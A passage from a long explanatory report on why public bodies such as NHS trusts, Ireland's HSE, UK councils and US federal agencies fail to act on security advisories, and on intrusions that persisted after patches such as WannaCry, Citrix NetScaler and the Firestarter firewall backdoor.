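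Sir Amyas Morse, who then headed the National Audit Office, said that basic IT security would have prevented the attack. The measures were basic, as he said, but they were harder to carry out in a hospital with thousands of machines, some of which their manufacturers controlled in practice.

### Nobody checked

Before 12 May the Department had no formal way to find out whether trusts had followed an alert. According to HEFMA's *Lessons learned from WannaCry*, MPs later concluded that the Department had relied too much on trusts' own assessments of how prepared they were. The Department also held little information about trusts' equipment. When the National Crime Agency began its investigation, its officers had to collect internet addresses and details of affected devices from every site.

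Some warnings may not have reached the right person. Shaw admitted to the Public Accounts Committee that before WannaCry NHS Digital had no list of the chief information officers and security leads it needed to write to. NHS Digital issued 39 alerts between March and May 2017, about three a week, and the staff who received them had to pick out the ones about threats that could close a hospital.

NHS Digital had one independent source of information, its on-site inspections of trusts' cyber security. By 12 May it had inspected 88 of the 236 trusts, and none had passed. The inspections were voluntary, and NHS Digital could not order a trust to fix the problems it found.

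Wormald defended the results as a way to find weaknesses, and Shaw noted that the standard was high. Both points are fair, but when every trust fails, officials can't easily tell from the results which trusts to worry about most. Each trust and its board received a report listing its specific weaknesses.

Wormald told the committee that the Department could make trusts act through the CQC and NHS Improvement, the body that oversaw trusts' performance. But neither was mainly concerned with technology. NHS Digital's inspectors could not compel trusts to fix the failures they found, and according to Shaw, before WannaCry NHS Digital shared its findings only with the trust concerned, so the regulators did not receive them.

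### Who followed the advice

NHS Digital's review of the attack concluded that organisations with relatively mature cyber security had mostly followed CareCERT's advice, while vulnerable trusts were not acting to improve. Trusts in general had not seen cyber security as a risk to patients and had overestimated their readiness for an attack. NHS Digital attributed this to poor understanding of the risk rather than neglect.

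If this is right, the advice most helped the hospitals that needed it least. More alerts of the same kind would mainly have given careful trusts more to read. It would also mean that the same organisations tended to fail at several steps, like the council that has neither an inventory nor anyone to read alerts.

The finding needs some caution because NHS Digital was judging how its own advice was received, and it had an interest in concluding that the advice was sound. A trust's patching record also affects how mature its security looks, so the two things NHS Digital linked are not wholly separate. Still, the conclusion fits the inspections, where some trusts failed solely because of patching.

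Shaw told MPs that trusts had patched in more than two-thirds of cases. He did not say how NHS Digital knew, and the figure is close to the share of trusts that escaped disruption, so he may have inferred it from that share. That would be a mistake, because an unpatched trust could also have escaped because its firewall was well configured or WannaCry had not reached it by Friday evening.

The National Audit Office also found that infected trusts tended to be large. Of the 34 infected trusts, 23 employed more staff than the median trust, compared with about 17 expected by chance, and 12 were in the top quarter. Some trusts told the auditors that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows, some unsupported. A large network also has more machines that staff can miss when patching, and WannaCry could spread between machines automatically. Being large therefore did not guarantee that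 a trust had mature security, whatever NHS Digital meant by the term.

The auditors found no clear relationship between trusts' leadership ratings and infection. The CQC had rated four of the 34 infected trusts (12%) as inadequate for leadership, against 7% of the uninfected organisations, a gap equivalent to one or two of the 34 trusts. The inspectors had not looked at cyber security when they gave the ratings, so good management may still have helped. Wormald told MPs that the less affected trusts seemed to be those whose boards took a wider interest in cyber security, but he gave no figures.

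Luck also makes these comparisons less reliable. Twenty-nine of the infected trusts were in the North or in the Midlands and East, and NHS England believes that WannaCry reached those regions earlier in the day. Badly protected trusts elsewhere may have escaped infection because the researcher stopped the attack before it reached them.

Trusts that had already been attacked were not necessarily better protected either. The 34 trusts infected by WannaCry included Northern Lincolnshire and Goole, which had cancelled 2,800 appointments after a ransomware attack in October 2016, and Barts, one of the largest trusts in England, which had been attacked in January 2017.

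### Friday afternoon

The first trusts reported problems late in the morning. NHS Digital told the Department just after 1 p.m., when it had heard from four trusts. By 4 p.m. 16 trusts had reported problems, and NHS England declared a major incident. At 4.55 p.m. NHS Digital sent the whole health service a bulletin describing the ransomware and how to deal with it. Officials did not decide until 6.45 p.m. that NHS England would lead the response.

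The Department had a plan for a cyber attack but had never tested it locally. Smart told the Public Accounts Committee that a test was due but WannaCry came first. Without clear instructions, some hospitals called NHS England, some called NHS Digital and some called the police.

Nearly four hours passed between the first report to the Department and the bulletin, and in that time managers decided for themselves what to do. Some shut down computers, while others disconnected from N3 or cut off email. In Yorkshire and Humber, local management told all staff to power down every device. The National Audit Office attributes part of the disruption at the 46 uninfected trusts to this lack of timely central direction. Others of the 46 were disrupted because they shared records or systems with an infected trust that had shut down.

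Switching off computers before the kill switch worked was probably sensible for a hospital with unpatched machines. A fully patched hospital that did the same lost access to its records and test results for very little extra safety. Managers needed an up-to-date inventory and early advice to know which situation they were in, and many had neither.

Of these choices, cutting off email did the most harm. NHSmail, the health service's email system, was not infected and did not spread WannaCry, so disconnecting from it did little to keep the program out. It also stopped trusts from receiving the advice that national bodies sent by email. On 14 May, NHS England and NHS Digital emailed all trusts telling them not to pay the ransom, but some never received the message. NHS Improvement telephoned chief executives, and staff shared information on WhatsApp, which was unofficial but, by most accounts,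 worked well.

No council reported an infection, but Smart found that several had disconnected from N3 as a precaution and some had quarantined emails from the NHS. This broke a link that hospitals and council social workers use every day, because they have to agree on a patient's care before discharge.

### The midnight return

On the evening of 12 May, NHS England's emergency teams required every provider to send a return by midnight. Nobody had asked for such a return in the previous eight weeks. Unaffected providers had to confirm that they had installed the patch. Affected providers had to confirm that they had done the repair work, could restore their systems, and either could keep emergency services running or had other arrangements in place.

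These returns were poor evidence. The people who knew the answers were often the technicians who had to install the patch, and many trusts had no email. Smart found that national bodies had no process for checking the returns, and that NHS England and NHS Digital asked hospitals for information separately, so some had to answer the same question more than once. Some officials asked individual GP practices about patches that the practices' IT suppliers were responsible for.

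Officials devised the return within hours, so technical difficulty does not explain why nobody checked in March and April. If they had asked the same question after the first alert, the answers would have been just as unreliable, but they could have rung the trusts that did not reply before the attack. After the attack, NHS England and NHS Improvement asked every trust's board to confirm that it had implemented all 39 alerts and secured its firewalls.

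### The 2018 review

Smart's review, published in February 2018, made 22 recommendations. To settle the argument about downtime, he wanted a board-level director, working with the medical director, to have authority to order regular maintenance of critical systems. He asked trusts to include software updates in their supplier contracts, and NHS Digital to keep track of the technology trusts used. He also proposed annual rehearsals, ways to reach hospitals without email, and a plan from each NHS organisation to meet a recognised security standard, Cyber Essentials Plus, by June 2021. Later security requirements made some of these measures compulsory.

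Smart also made a riskier recommendation, that NHS Digital should in the longer term be able to disconnect an organisation or a whole part of the country to contain a virus. That could stop an infection from spreading through the shared network, but NHS Digital would then be causing the kind of disruption that many of the 46 uninfected trusts had suffered. Smart told MPs that nobody would use such a power lightly.

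The Department had not worked out what each recommendation would cost. Wormald told the Public Accounts Committee that the Department had set aside £150 million over two years as an initial investment and that trusts would have to pay for much of their own protection.

Shaw pointed out that two later attacks, NotPetya and Bad Rabbit, had used the same vulnerabilities without affecting any health organisation. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the NHS had improved, since both attacks mainly hit Ukraine and Russia and the NHS may have had little exposure to them.

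By February 2018 NHS Digital had assessed the cyber security of 200 trusts, and all had failed. Some had still not applied critical patches, according to ITPro's *One year after WannaCry, zero NHS trusts pass cyber security assessment*. Smart told MPs that he was almost less worried about the trusts with the most work to do, because they knew it, than about those that had escaped infection and took this as proof of their own good work.

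## Why do public bodies still not act on advice they have received?

Many NHS organisations blamed their slow patching before WannaCry on fear of interrupting care. Later research supports this explanation, but only as one cause among several. Technicians who intend to install a patch may spend months waiting for other people. They may also be short-staffed, receive more notices than they can read, and have machines for which no patch exists.

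### Waiting for other people

The most detailed evidence on delay in a health service comes from Australia. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) examines a state government's health agency and the American multinational it paid to patch the operating systems on 1,500 servers. Staff from both organisations met every fortnight and recorded each job in shared spreadsheets. The researchers analysed the entries from October 2016 to May 2021 and sat in on 66 of the meetings.

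The researchers counted a patching job as late if it overran the agency's own timetable, which allowed two days to learn of a new patch, a week to assess it, a week to test it and two weeks to install it. Of 232 closed jobs, they excluded 43 for reasons such as duplicate entries or missing dates. Of the remaining 189, 132 (about 70%) were late and 57 were on time.

This does not mean that 70% of patches were late. The spreadsheets held 268 entries for 1,500 servers over more than four years, so most patches that went in smoothly were probably never recorded. However, the researchers could not time the 36 jobs that were still open, which may include some of the longest delays.

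Most late jobs had more than one cause. The researchers counted 417 mentions of causes across the 132 late jobs, about three per job. Poor coordination made up 24.9% of the mentions, and late information from somebody else 16.8%. The next most common causes were the complexity of the patches (13.7%), work that needed human judgement because the tools could not do it (13.4%), and shortages of staff, time or equipment (9.6%). Restrictions on interrupting services made up only 6%.

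That 6% is about 25 mentions, so these restrictions affected at most a fifth of the late jobs. But the figure understates the effect of downtime. Hospitals were slow to approve restarts because a restart takes a system out of use, and the researchers classed these delays as coordination problems. One participant said that even with approval, staff always rang the ambulance service before patching to make sure they would not shut down a system in the middle of an operation.

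Still, most coordination delays arose inside the two organisations rather than with hospitals or software makers. Staff missed emails because they got so many. Some did not know whom to contact when an installation failed. The teams had no shared online record of their servers, so they had to ask each other which software versions were running. In one case, the installation slot for a server clashed with its nightly backup. Somebody proposed a different slot in May 2019, but five weeks later the managers who had to approve it had not replied. Replacing an outdated web browser on some servers should have taken a week but took 11 months, partly because nobody had confirmed a price quotation.

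Just over half of the delays (54%) happened while technicians were installing patches, but the longest ones came earlier, while staff were testing a patch or working out whether they needed it. Those delays averaged 3.6 months.

Marking an alert as urgent may hurry the technician who reads it, but not the manager whose approval the technician needs. The Australian teams dealt with this partly by agreeing in advance to install the most critical patches within 48 hours. Such an agreement lets people argue about downtime before an emergency happens.

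Dissanayake and colleagues studied one outsourced arrangement and warn that some of the causes of delay may be particular to it. A small council whose technicians sit in one room has fewer people to wait for, so its delays are more likely to come from having too few technicians.

### Too many notices, and hard to match

Staff have to decide which notices matter before they can seek approval to act on them. In *From Chaos to Consistency*, Wunder, Aurich and Benenson (2024) surveyed 197 people who regularly handle security advisories, which are notices from software makers and security organisations that describe a vulnerability and how to deal with it. Over 90% dealt with advisories at least once a week. On average they subscribed to 12 mailing lists or similar services, and many often received advisories about products they did not have.

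Most respondents did not think they were missing important advisories. They can't be sure of this, but it is plausible, since using several overlapping sources makes it less likely that they will miss a serious flaw. Sorting through those sources takes time, however. Only 24% found it easy to match the products in an advisory to their own systems, while 43% found it complicated.

Often the difficulty is that an advisory and the recipient's inventory use different names for the same product. The manufacturer may give the exact model number, while the inventory lists only the product family or a name somebody typed in years ago. A person who knows the equipment can tell that the two entries match, but software comparing the two lists may miss the match. The Common Security Advisory Framework, a standard machine-readable format for advisories, would help, but about a third of the respondents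 had never come across it. It also works only if the recipient has an up-to-date inventory, and about 60% of respondents had a system for keeping one. A third used some automation to process advisories. Another 42% did not want automation, some for good reasons. One pointed out that makers of specialised software often test their updates badly, so an update that installs itself can break a working system.

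The survey is better evidence of what handling advisories involves than of how many organisations struggle with it. More than half of the respondents were in Germany, a quarter worked in education, and most considered themselves advanced or expert in IT security. Organisations with nobody to read advisories had little reason to respond. The survey also covered advisories in general, most of which come from manufacturers rather than national agencies. An agency's alert arrives in the same inbox as the rest, and the agency can't assume that the reader will recognise it as the important one.

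### Warnings about their own machines

A public body can fail to act even on a warning about its own computers, which is clearly relevant to it. Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs public hospitals and community care, had several such warnings before a ransomware attack in May 2021. The consultancy PwC reviewed the attack for the HSE's board and published its account that December.

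On 18 March 2021 somebody at Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) opened a malicious Excel file sent by email. On 31 March the HSE's antivirus software detected two tools on the same computer that ransomware gangs commonly use. The software was set only to record threats, so it did not block them. On 13 May the antivirus supplier emailed the HSE's security team about unresolved threats on at least 16 systems, going back to 7 May. The team arranged for colleagues to restart the servers. Early the next morning the attackers set off the ransomware. The HSE shut down its IT systems across the country and took four months to recover fully.

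The same attackers had got into Ireland's Department of Health. The Irish National Cyber Security Centre learned of suspicious activity there on 13 May and began an investigation. When the attackers tried to run ransomware on the department's network the next morning, antivirus software and the investigators' newly installed tools stopped them.

The department and the HSE had evidence of the same attackers at about the same time. The department treated it as a possible intrusion and called for help, while the HSE's staff treated it as a technical fault. But the department had a much easier job, as a ministry with one fairly small network. The HSE had more than 70,000 computers, about 30,000 of them running Windows 7, which Microsoft no longer supported. PwC found that the HSE had only about 15 full-time staff working on cyber security and no senior executive in charge of it. Nobody there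 was responsible for deciding whether a few alerts meant that hospitals were under attack.

### Patches that were there to install

The UK Electoral Commission, which oversees elections and holds copies of the electoral registers, did not install available patches in time, even though it did not share hospitals' fear of downtime. Microsoft released fixes for a set of flaws in Exchange, its email server software, in April and May 2021. In August attackers used those flaws to get into the Commission's email server, and the Commission did not discover the intrusion until October 2022. The registers contained the names and addresses of about 40 million people.

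In its July 2024 reprimand, the ICO found that the Electoral Commission had not kept its servers up to date, had no adequate procedure for patching, and had many accounts whose passwords were still identical or similar to those the IT help desk had first issued. The UK government has attributed the attack to hackers affiliated with the Chinese state. This did not affect the ICO's conclusion, because the attackers got in through a flaw that already had a published fix and that any competent attacker could have exploited. The Commission has since spent heavily on its security, and according to the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025), the ICO has confirmed that the Commission took the necessary steps.

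The case of Hackney, a council in east London, is less straightforward. In October 2020 attackers encrypted about 440,000 of its files. The attack affected at least 280,000 residents, and some services took more than a year to recover. The ICO reprimanded the council in the same month as it reprimanded the Commission. Hackney did have a system for managing patches, but the ICO found that staff had not applied it to every device. The attackers had also used an old account that was no longer needed but was still connected to the council's servers and had a weak password.

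Hackney rejected the reprimand and said that the ICO had misunderstood the facts and misapplied the law. Whether or not the council broke its legal duties, the ICO's account describes a common kind of failure. A council can accept the right advice and buy a system to carry it out but leave some machines outside that system, and its managers then have good reason to think the job is done.

The ICO and PwC looked only at bodies that attackers had already got into. Other councils may have the same forgotten accounts and unpatched servers without having suffered an attack, so the reviews can show how a breach happened but not how much each failing raises the risk of one.

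### Posts that nobody fills

The National Audit Office looked at a much wider group, made up of central government departments and the agencies they sponsor, whether or not they had suffered an attack. Its auditors carried out 42 interviews between May and October 2024 and read internal documents and data. They did not assess councils or the NHS.

In 2023–24 one in three cyber security posts in central government was vacant or held by temporary staff. In several departments more than half of the security team's posts were empty, which kept teams from doing basic work such as checking that systems met security standards. Among security architects, who design a network's defences, 70% were temporary.

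Temporary staff cost at least twice as much as permanent civil servants. They can be very good at the work, but a contractor who leaves after a year may take away much of the knowledge a team needs to respond to an alert, such as which server supports which service and who can approve a restart. In the Australian study, technicians often waited for this kind of information.

Departments blamed civil service pay and slow recruitment for the vacancies. Caps on staff numbers or recruitment freezes stopped some from using the training schemes that the centre of government offered. In 2024 the Cabinet Office's Government Security Group, which then led on security across government, predicted 751 cyber security vacancies by 2030. It calculated that its 19 schemes could fill 399 of these if it funded them all, but it had money for only some.

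If departments with national budgets struggle this much to hire, small councils probably struggle more, though the auditors have no figures for them.

### Money and old machines

In 2021 ministers allocated £1.3 billion to departments for cyber security and for dealing with legacy systems, old systems that their makers no longer update or that few people can maintain. By January 2023 departments had paid for the most urgent security work. Some then cut their security programmes significantly to pay for other things. The Government Security Group told ministers in April 2024 that the reasons included funding cuts, a lack of skilled staff, problems with contractors and slow approvals.

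The committee of MPs that examined the audit's findings concluded that departments' spending decisions had not reflected the urgency of the threat, as reported in UKAuthority's *MPs highlight gaps in Whitehall's cyber resilience*.

Lack of money most directly stops a public body from following advice when it relies on legacy systems. An alert to install a patch is no help if the manufacturer has stopped making patches. The body then has to replace the system, pay for special support or isolate it from the rest of the network, and each of these is a project that needs time and a budget.

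Departments reported at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024 and had no fully funded plan for dealing with 120 of them (53%). The most dangerous systems were more likely to have full funding. Of the 63 that officials rated "red", because problems were both likely and serious, 49 had full funding, compared with 59 of the other 165.

Spending money on the worst systems first makes sense, but the ratings are a weak guide to which systems those are. They relied on departments' own assessments, which were not detailed and mixed cyber security with other risks. An attacker can also get in through an unimportant legacy system and move on to important ones, so a system's low rating may not reflect the danger it creates.

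Old technology made the ransomware attack on the British Library much worse. A gang broke into its systems in October 2023 and demanded 20 bitcoin, then worth about £600,000, which the Library refused to pay. Its outdated network design had let the attackers reach more systems than a modern design would have, and it could not simply restore some of its old applications because they would not run on new servers. By March 2024 the attack had cost about £600,000 in direct extra spending. The Library told the auditors that the final bill would be many times higher, and it was still rebuilding in January 2025.

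A finance director could have saved money in every annual budget by keeping those old systems, while the cost of the attack fell on whoever was in charge in 2023. This may be why departments keep postponing the work even when their own risk registers list cyber attack as a major risk.

Legacy systems are also hard to count. By May 2025 the Public Accounts Committee was using a figure of 319 systems in 28 organisations, about a quarter rated red, according to Civil Service World's *Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn*. The increase from 228 may mean only that departments had searched more thoroughly. In February 2026 DSIT's permanent secretary, Emran Mian, told MPs that the department had not updated its legacy data during 2025, so some systems on the list might already be fixed and others might have become legacy since. Mian added, in a letter reproduced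 in Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), that the data covered only departments and the agencies they sponsor.

DSIT estimated in January 2026 that legacy technology makes up 28% of the government's systems. It also conceded that the government would miss its 2030 target for every public body to withstand known vulnerabilities and attack methods.

### Nobody sure whose job it is

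Departments that struggled to tell the central cyber organisations apart also did not always know what help those organisations offered. The National Audit Office found that one of them, the Cyber Government Security Centre, gave free security advice but had to contact departments itself to tell them about it, because nobody at the centre of government was coordinating the offer. The NCSC also offered to help departments rehearse their response to an attack, but few accepted.

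Central government was not checking closely on progress either. In April 2024 the Government Security Group told departments to start writing plans for carrying out the government's cyber security strategy. By January 2025 it had not asked them for regular progress reports or shared its own plan showing who should do what by when. It was also short of staff, with about a third of the posts in its cyber team vacant when it set the team up in 2022.

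In departments, the people who set budgets often had no specialist to tell them what an alert meant. The most senior boards often had no members with digital or cyber expertise. Officials who draw up contracts or design policies did not always think about security, even though a badly written contract can leave nobody responsible for installing patches.

It is hard to say how much of the inaction this confusion over responsibilities caused. A clear list of responsibilities would not have provided the money for 120 legacy systems. But in the Australian study, not knowing whom to ask caused delays even though the work was under way and the money mostly agreed. In January 2026 a minister told the UK Parliament that the new Government Cyber Unit would hold departments to account and give them more direct help.

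### Can it be reasonable to ignore advice?

The causes so far keep public bodies from following advice they ought to follow, but some advice may not be worth following. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009), a researcher at Microsoft, argued that ordinary computer users are often right to ignore security experts' advice, because everyone who follows it spends time and effort, while only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit.

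If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours sorting it out, the average loss is six minutes per user per year. Advice that completely prevented the attack would be worth following only if it took each user less than about one second a day.

If a fraction *p* of users suffers a harm *H* each year, and advice lowers that fraction by Δ*p*, following the advice is worthwhile only if its cost per user is less than Δ*p* × *H*. Herley thought experts usually checked only whether the advice did some good (Δ*p* > 0), which is a much easier test to pass.

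Herley then applied the test to phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. About 0.37% of users fell victim each year. If each victim lost 10 hours, the average loss across all users was 2.2 minutes a year. A user who spent one minute a day checking web addresses would spend 365 minutes a year on it, about 164 times the average loss to phishing. Including the money lost did not change the result much, since American banks generally refunded victims and total losses came to about 33 cents per user.

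These sums hold only if victims are rare and lose little, the advice demands daily effort from everybody, and the attack does little damage to anyone but the victims. Herley's paper is about individuals, and none of its examples is about a hospital.

The clearest difference is the size of the losses. After the 2024 attack on Synnovis, two London NHS trusts had to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. Hospitals also employ technicians whose job includes installing patches, so this work does not fall to every nurse.

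The same test can therefore lead to opposite decisions on two alerts at the same hospital. Suppose, with invented figures, that a successful attack would cost the hospital £10 million, and that leaving a flaw in its internet gateway unpatched for a month carries a 1% chance of one. The expected loss is £100,000. If patching costs £10,000 in night work and a short outage, the hospital should do it at once. If the flaw is instead on an isolated machine where the chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss is £100, and the hospital can reasonably leave it until the next routine round of patching.

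Herley's argument therefore applies to how hospitals handle advice as a whole, but not to urgent alerts about exposed systems. A trust that tried to act immediately on everything from a dozen mailing lists would spend more than it saved. Herley's recommendations also suit hospitals well. Advisers should rank their advice, withdraw what is out of date and admit that attention to one warning leaves less for others.

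Updates also carry risks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. DSIT cites an estimate that this cost the UK economy between £1.7 billion and £2.3 billion. Most of the affected organisations were not at fault, having only let a trusted supplier update their machines. A hospital can therefore reasonably test a patch for a few days before installing it everywhere, unless attackers are already using the flaw.

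Herley argued that users were right to ignore the advice because following it would have cost society more than the crime did. For hospitals, ignoring advice can cost society more than following it, because other people bear much of the harm. Managers who put off a patch save their own staff's time and avoid complaints about downtime. If an attack follows, patients have their operations cancelled, neighbouring hospitals take the ambulances, and national bodies pay for part of the recovery. The delay may therefore be rational given the managers' own budget and still be bad for the public.

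Herley also asked for data on how often people who ignore a piece of advice come to harm, and hospital managers still lack it. The National Audit Office reports that around 310 of the 777 incidents the NCSC managed between September 2020 and August 2021 were aimed at the public sector. A manager cannot work out from these figures how much more likely an attack becomes if a particular patch waits until the end of the month.

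## How can a body follow the advice and still be breached?

A technician can read an alert on the day it arrives, follow its instructions and report the job finished, and the organisation can still be breached. The update may not contain the fix, or the flaw may be in software nobody there knows about. Attackers may also have broken in before the patch existed, in which case installing it won't remove them.

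### The wrong version

On 25 September 2025 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to deal with two flaws in Cisco firewalls that attackers were already using. The order, *ED 25-03* (2025), gave them until the end of the next day to install Cisco's latest updates on the devices they meant to keep. Each agency also had to send CISA an inventory of its affected devices by 2 October, with details of what it had done to them.

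CISA's staff checked the inventories and found devices marked "patched" that still ran software with the flaws. The Record reported that attackers were exploiting those versions inside federal agencies. On 12 November, CISA added in its *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* (2025) that it knew of multiple organisations that wrongly believed they had installed the necessary updates. It is unclear how many devices this affected.

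According to SecurityWeek, the September order contained no version numbers, and some agencies could not find the right software. The right version is easy to miss because Cisco maintains several release lines of its firewall software at once, and each line gets its own fix. For a later problem with the same firewalls, Cisco (2026) listed six lines of one product, with 9.16.4.92 as the first safe version in one line and 9.18.4.135 in another. A firewall running 9.18.4.100 therefore lacks the fix, even though its version number is higher than 9.16.4.92.

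CISA had a reason to write "latest", since Cisco might release a better fix the following week. The order also told agencies to install any later update within 48 hours. But "this version or newer" would have covered a later fix too, and in November CISA published a list of minimum versions. It also told agencies to take extra precautions with any device they had updated after 26 September, because attackers had had longer to get into it.

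CISA could catch the mistake because the inventories evidently recorded more than the word "patched". If an NHS trust's technicians installed the wrong update in response to an alert, officials would probably see only that the alert was marked "complete".

### Software the scanner did not find

Some organisations never reach the point of choosing an update. Between November 2022 and early January 2023, investigators found signs of intruders on a web server at an American federal agency. The attackers had used a flaw disclosed in 2019 in Telerik UI, a set of ready-made components for building websites. The agency's copy dated from 2013.

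The agency did run a vulnerability scanner, a program that searches computers for software with known flaws, and the scanner had the right test for this one. CISA's *Threat Actors Exploit Progress Telerik Vulnerabilities in Multiple U.S. Government IIS Servers* (2023) attributes the scanner's failure to find the flaw to the way Telerik was installed. The scanner detected only programs installed with Windows' standard installer. The agency's developers had used an automated system for releasing code, which put Telerik in a folder that the scanner did not normally search.

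Staff who answer a warning with "this does not affect us" are usually relying on a clean scan. The agency's staff could have given that answer in good faith to every warning about Telerik while at least two groups of attackers were using the server, one of them from August 2021. Antivirus software detected some of the attackers' files that same month, more than a year before the investigation.

The damage seems to have been small. Investigators found no sign that the attackers had moved on to other machines, and the account that ran the web server had so few permissions that many of the attackers' attempts to write files failed. Restricting such accounts is standing advice, and here it limited the effect of a flaw that nobody at the agency had noticed.

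CISA published its Telerik advisory in March 2023. On 14 April, attackers got into a second federal agency's web server through an older Telerik flaw. Working attack code for that flaw had been public since January 2018, and the server's copy of Telerik dated from 2009. It is unclear whether staff at the agency had searched for Telerik and missed this copy or had not searched at all.

CISA now recommends comparing scan results with a list of the services actually running, and searching all the files of web applications, not just the usual folders. That is a lot to ask of a small council whose website came from a supplier. Searching for one file is more realistic. Investigators at the second agency identified the version from a file called Telerik.Web.UI.dll, and anyone with access to a server can search for that name without a scanner.

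### What a patch leaves in place

A patch stops attackers from using a flaw, but it does not undo what they did before it was installed.

An attacker who has used a flaw to run commands on a server usually tries to set up access that doesn't depend on it. One way is to leave a web shell, a small program that accepts instructions over the internet and looks like any other file on a web server. The attacker can also copy passwords, or the digital keys that machines use to prove their identity to each other, and later log in like a member of staff. Taking over a session, the period during which a system treats a user as logged in, requires no password. From there the attacker can move to other computers, which may never have had the original flaw. All of this access can continue after the flaw is patched, and the technician who installs the patch sees the same "update successful" message whether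 or not an attacker is inside.

A body that follows the advice is most at risk when attackers find a flaw before the software's maker does, because they can exploit it before a patch exists. A hospital that installs the patch within an hour of its release may already have been breached in the preceding weeks.

### The Dutch prosecution service, 2025

Staff at the Dutch public prosecution service (Openbaar Ministerie) rely on Citrix NetScaler to reach its office systems. In June 2025 Citrix disclosed two serious NetScaler flaws. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre first warned about one on 18 June, and Citrix announced the other on 25 June. The centre repeated its warnings in early July.

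*Prosecution department goes offline due to software “weakness”* (DutchNews.nl, 2025) reported that the Dutch prosecution service had installed the patches Citrix recommended. But on the evening of 17 July the service cut its internal systems off from the internet. That night the justice minister, David van Weel, told the lower house of parliament in a letter that an analysis of the systems had given reason to believe somebody had exploited the Citrix flaw (*Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid*, Tweede Kamer, 2025).

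Staff could no longer work remotely and outsiders could barely reach the service, although officials said no court cases were delayed. Answering questions from MPs, Van Weel (2025) agreed that disconnecting was a drastic measure but said the service had considered it unavoidable. On 4 August he told the Tweede Kamer that a forensic investigation had confirmed the intrusion and that the service would reconnect step by step.

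The ministry said in July that the patches had not fully removed the flaw, but the centre's own advice points to a different cause. On 18 July, the day after the disconnection, the centre revised its June advisory, the Dutch NCSC's *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in Citrix NetScaler ADC en NetScaler Gateway* (2025), to explain that a system could remain at risk after the update because existing sessions stayed active. An attacker who had got in before the update could keep access through such a session.

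The revised advisory told owners to install the update, then end every open session, then search their logs for signs of intrusion. Citrix had listed two kinds of session to end. A security researcher had pointed out in a blog post on 15 July that three more kinds needed ending, and the centre adopted the longer list. A technician who had followed Citrix's instructions could therefore have left an intruder logged in.

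In August the centre announced that attackers had broken into several critical Dutch organisations through the other flaw, which Citrix disclosed on 25 June. The attackers had been exploiting it since early May, about seven weeks before a patch was available, and had erased their traces, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The centre warned that investigators might never answer every question about the attack. Investigators had found web shells on Citrix devices at several of these organisations, according to Techzine's *Citrix vulnerability affects several critical Dutch organizations*.

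That account named no victims, so the May date may not apply to the prosecution service. If the service's intruders got in through the May attacks, patching faster in June would not have kept them out. If they used the flaw that exposed sessions, faster patching might have helped, and so would ending the sessions. In both cases the missing step came after the patch. The centre had warned the service directly, and the service did what the early warnings asked.

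In its advice on the next NetScaler flaw, in late August 2025, the Dutch NCSC (2025) again urged owners to install the update quickly, but this time it also recommended running a script it had written to detect intruders. The script worked for the earlier flaw and later ones. A clean result is reassuring but can't be conclusive when the attackers are known to delete evidence.

### Six months behind a patched firewall

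An even clearer example, involving the Cisco firewalls, emerged in April 2026. CISA had noticed suspicious connections from a firewall at a federal agency that had installed the September 2025 patches as ordered. CISA and Britain's NCSC published a joint report, reproduced in Fixed Intel's *FIRESTARTER Backdoor* (2026). Attackers had probably broken in early in September 2025 and had installed a hidden program, Firestarter, before the patches existed. Firestarter survived the update, and in March 2026 the attackers used it to get back in without needing either of the original flaws.

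Firestarter survived because it copied itself to a safe place whenever the firewall began to shut down, and changed the list of programs that run at startup. Only cutting the power prevented this. The attackers had also been able to read the firewall's administrator passwords and private keys, so removing the program would not have been enough.

The agency had followed a compulsory order that did deal with intruders. The September directive required agencies to copy the memory of "public-facing Cisco ASA hardware appliances" and send it to CISA for analysis before patching them. For Firepower devices running Cisco's other firewall software, it required only the update. The infected machine was a Firepower running ASA software, so it does not clearly belong to either group.

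In April 2026 organisations received different instructions about the power cable:

| Who gave the instruction | Who had to follow it | What to do about the power |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Federal agencies | Send in a copy of the memory and leave the device plugged in until told otherwise |
| CISA | Other American organisations | Unplug it for a minute if Firestarter is found, then report |
| UK NCSC | British organisations | Report it if Firestarter is found, and unplug only if told to |
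| Cisco | All customers | Preferably rebuild the device, because unplugging can corrupt its disk |

FedRAMP (2026), the American programme that approves cloud services for federal use, required its suppliers to look for signs of intrusion, install the updates and then unplug the devices within six days, even if they had found nothing.

Each instruction has a sensible reason. A device's memory may hold the only evidence of what the attackers did, and losing power erases that evidence, so an agency that intends to investigate wants the device left on. A supplier that has already checked its devices loses little by unplugging them. But hospitals in Ohio and Leeds could find the same program on the same day and correctly do opposite things, and a technician who read more than one of these notices would have to work out which applied.

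Cisco, the firewall's manufacturer, gives the most thorough advice on what to do after a breach. If somebody has broken into a firewall, it recommends rebuilding the software from scratch, distrusting all the settings, and replacing the passwords, certificates and keys. CISA (2025), in advice issued with the FBI on attacks against Ivanti's remote-access equipment, similarly told owners to treat any passwords stored on the devices as stolen.

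Since June 2026, CISA's general rules for federal agencies have required them, in certain cases, to check whether somebody got into a system before they patched it (Binding Operational Directive 26-04, CISA 2026). IANS, an American security consultancy, complained in *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) that CISA had been vague about what the check involves. IANS expected it to mean searching for known traces of the attackers, such as file names and internet addresses. That method would take the least effort and be the easiest to evade. Cisco warned that Firestarter's file name could change, and the program left nothing in the logs that most monitoring systems read.

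### A federal agency within its deadline

In September 2025 CISA (2025) described its work at a large federal agency that attackers had entered the previous summer. They got in through internet-facing servers running GeoServer, a program for publishing maps and other geographical data.

| Date in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 June | Public disclosure of the GeoServer flaw |
| 11 July | Attackers enter the first GeoServer |
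| 15 July | CISA lists the flaw as under attack; the agency's detection software flags an attackers' tool on the first GeoServer, and nobody notices |
| 24 July | Attackers enter the second GeoServer through the same flaw |
| 31 July | Detection software flags a suspicious file on a database server |
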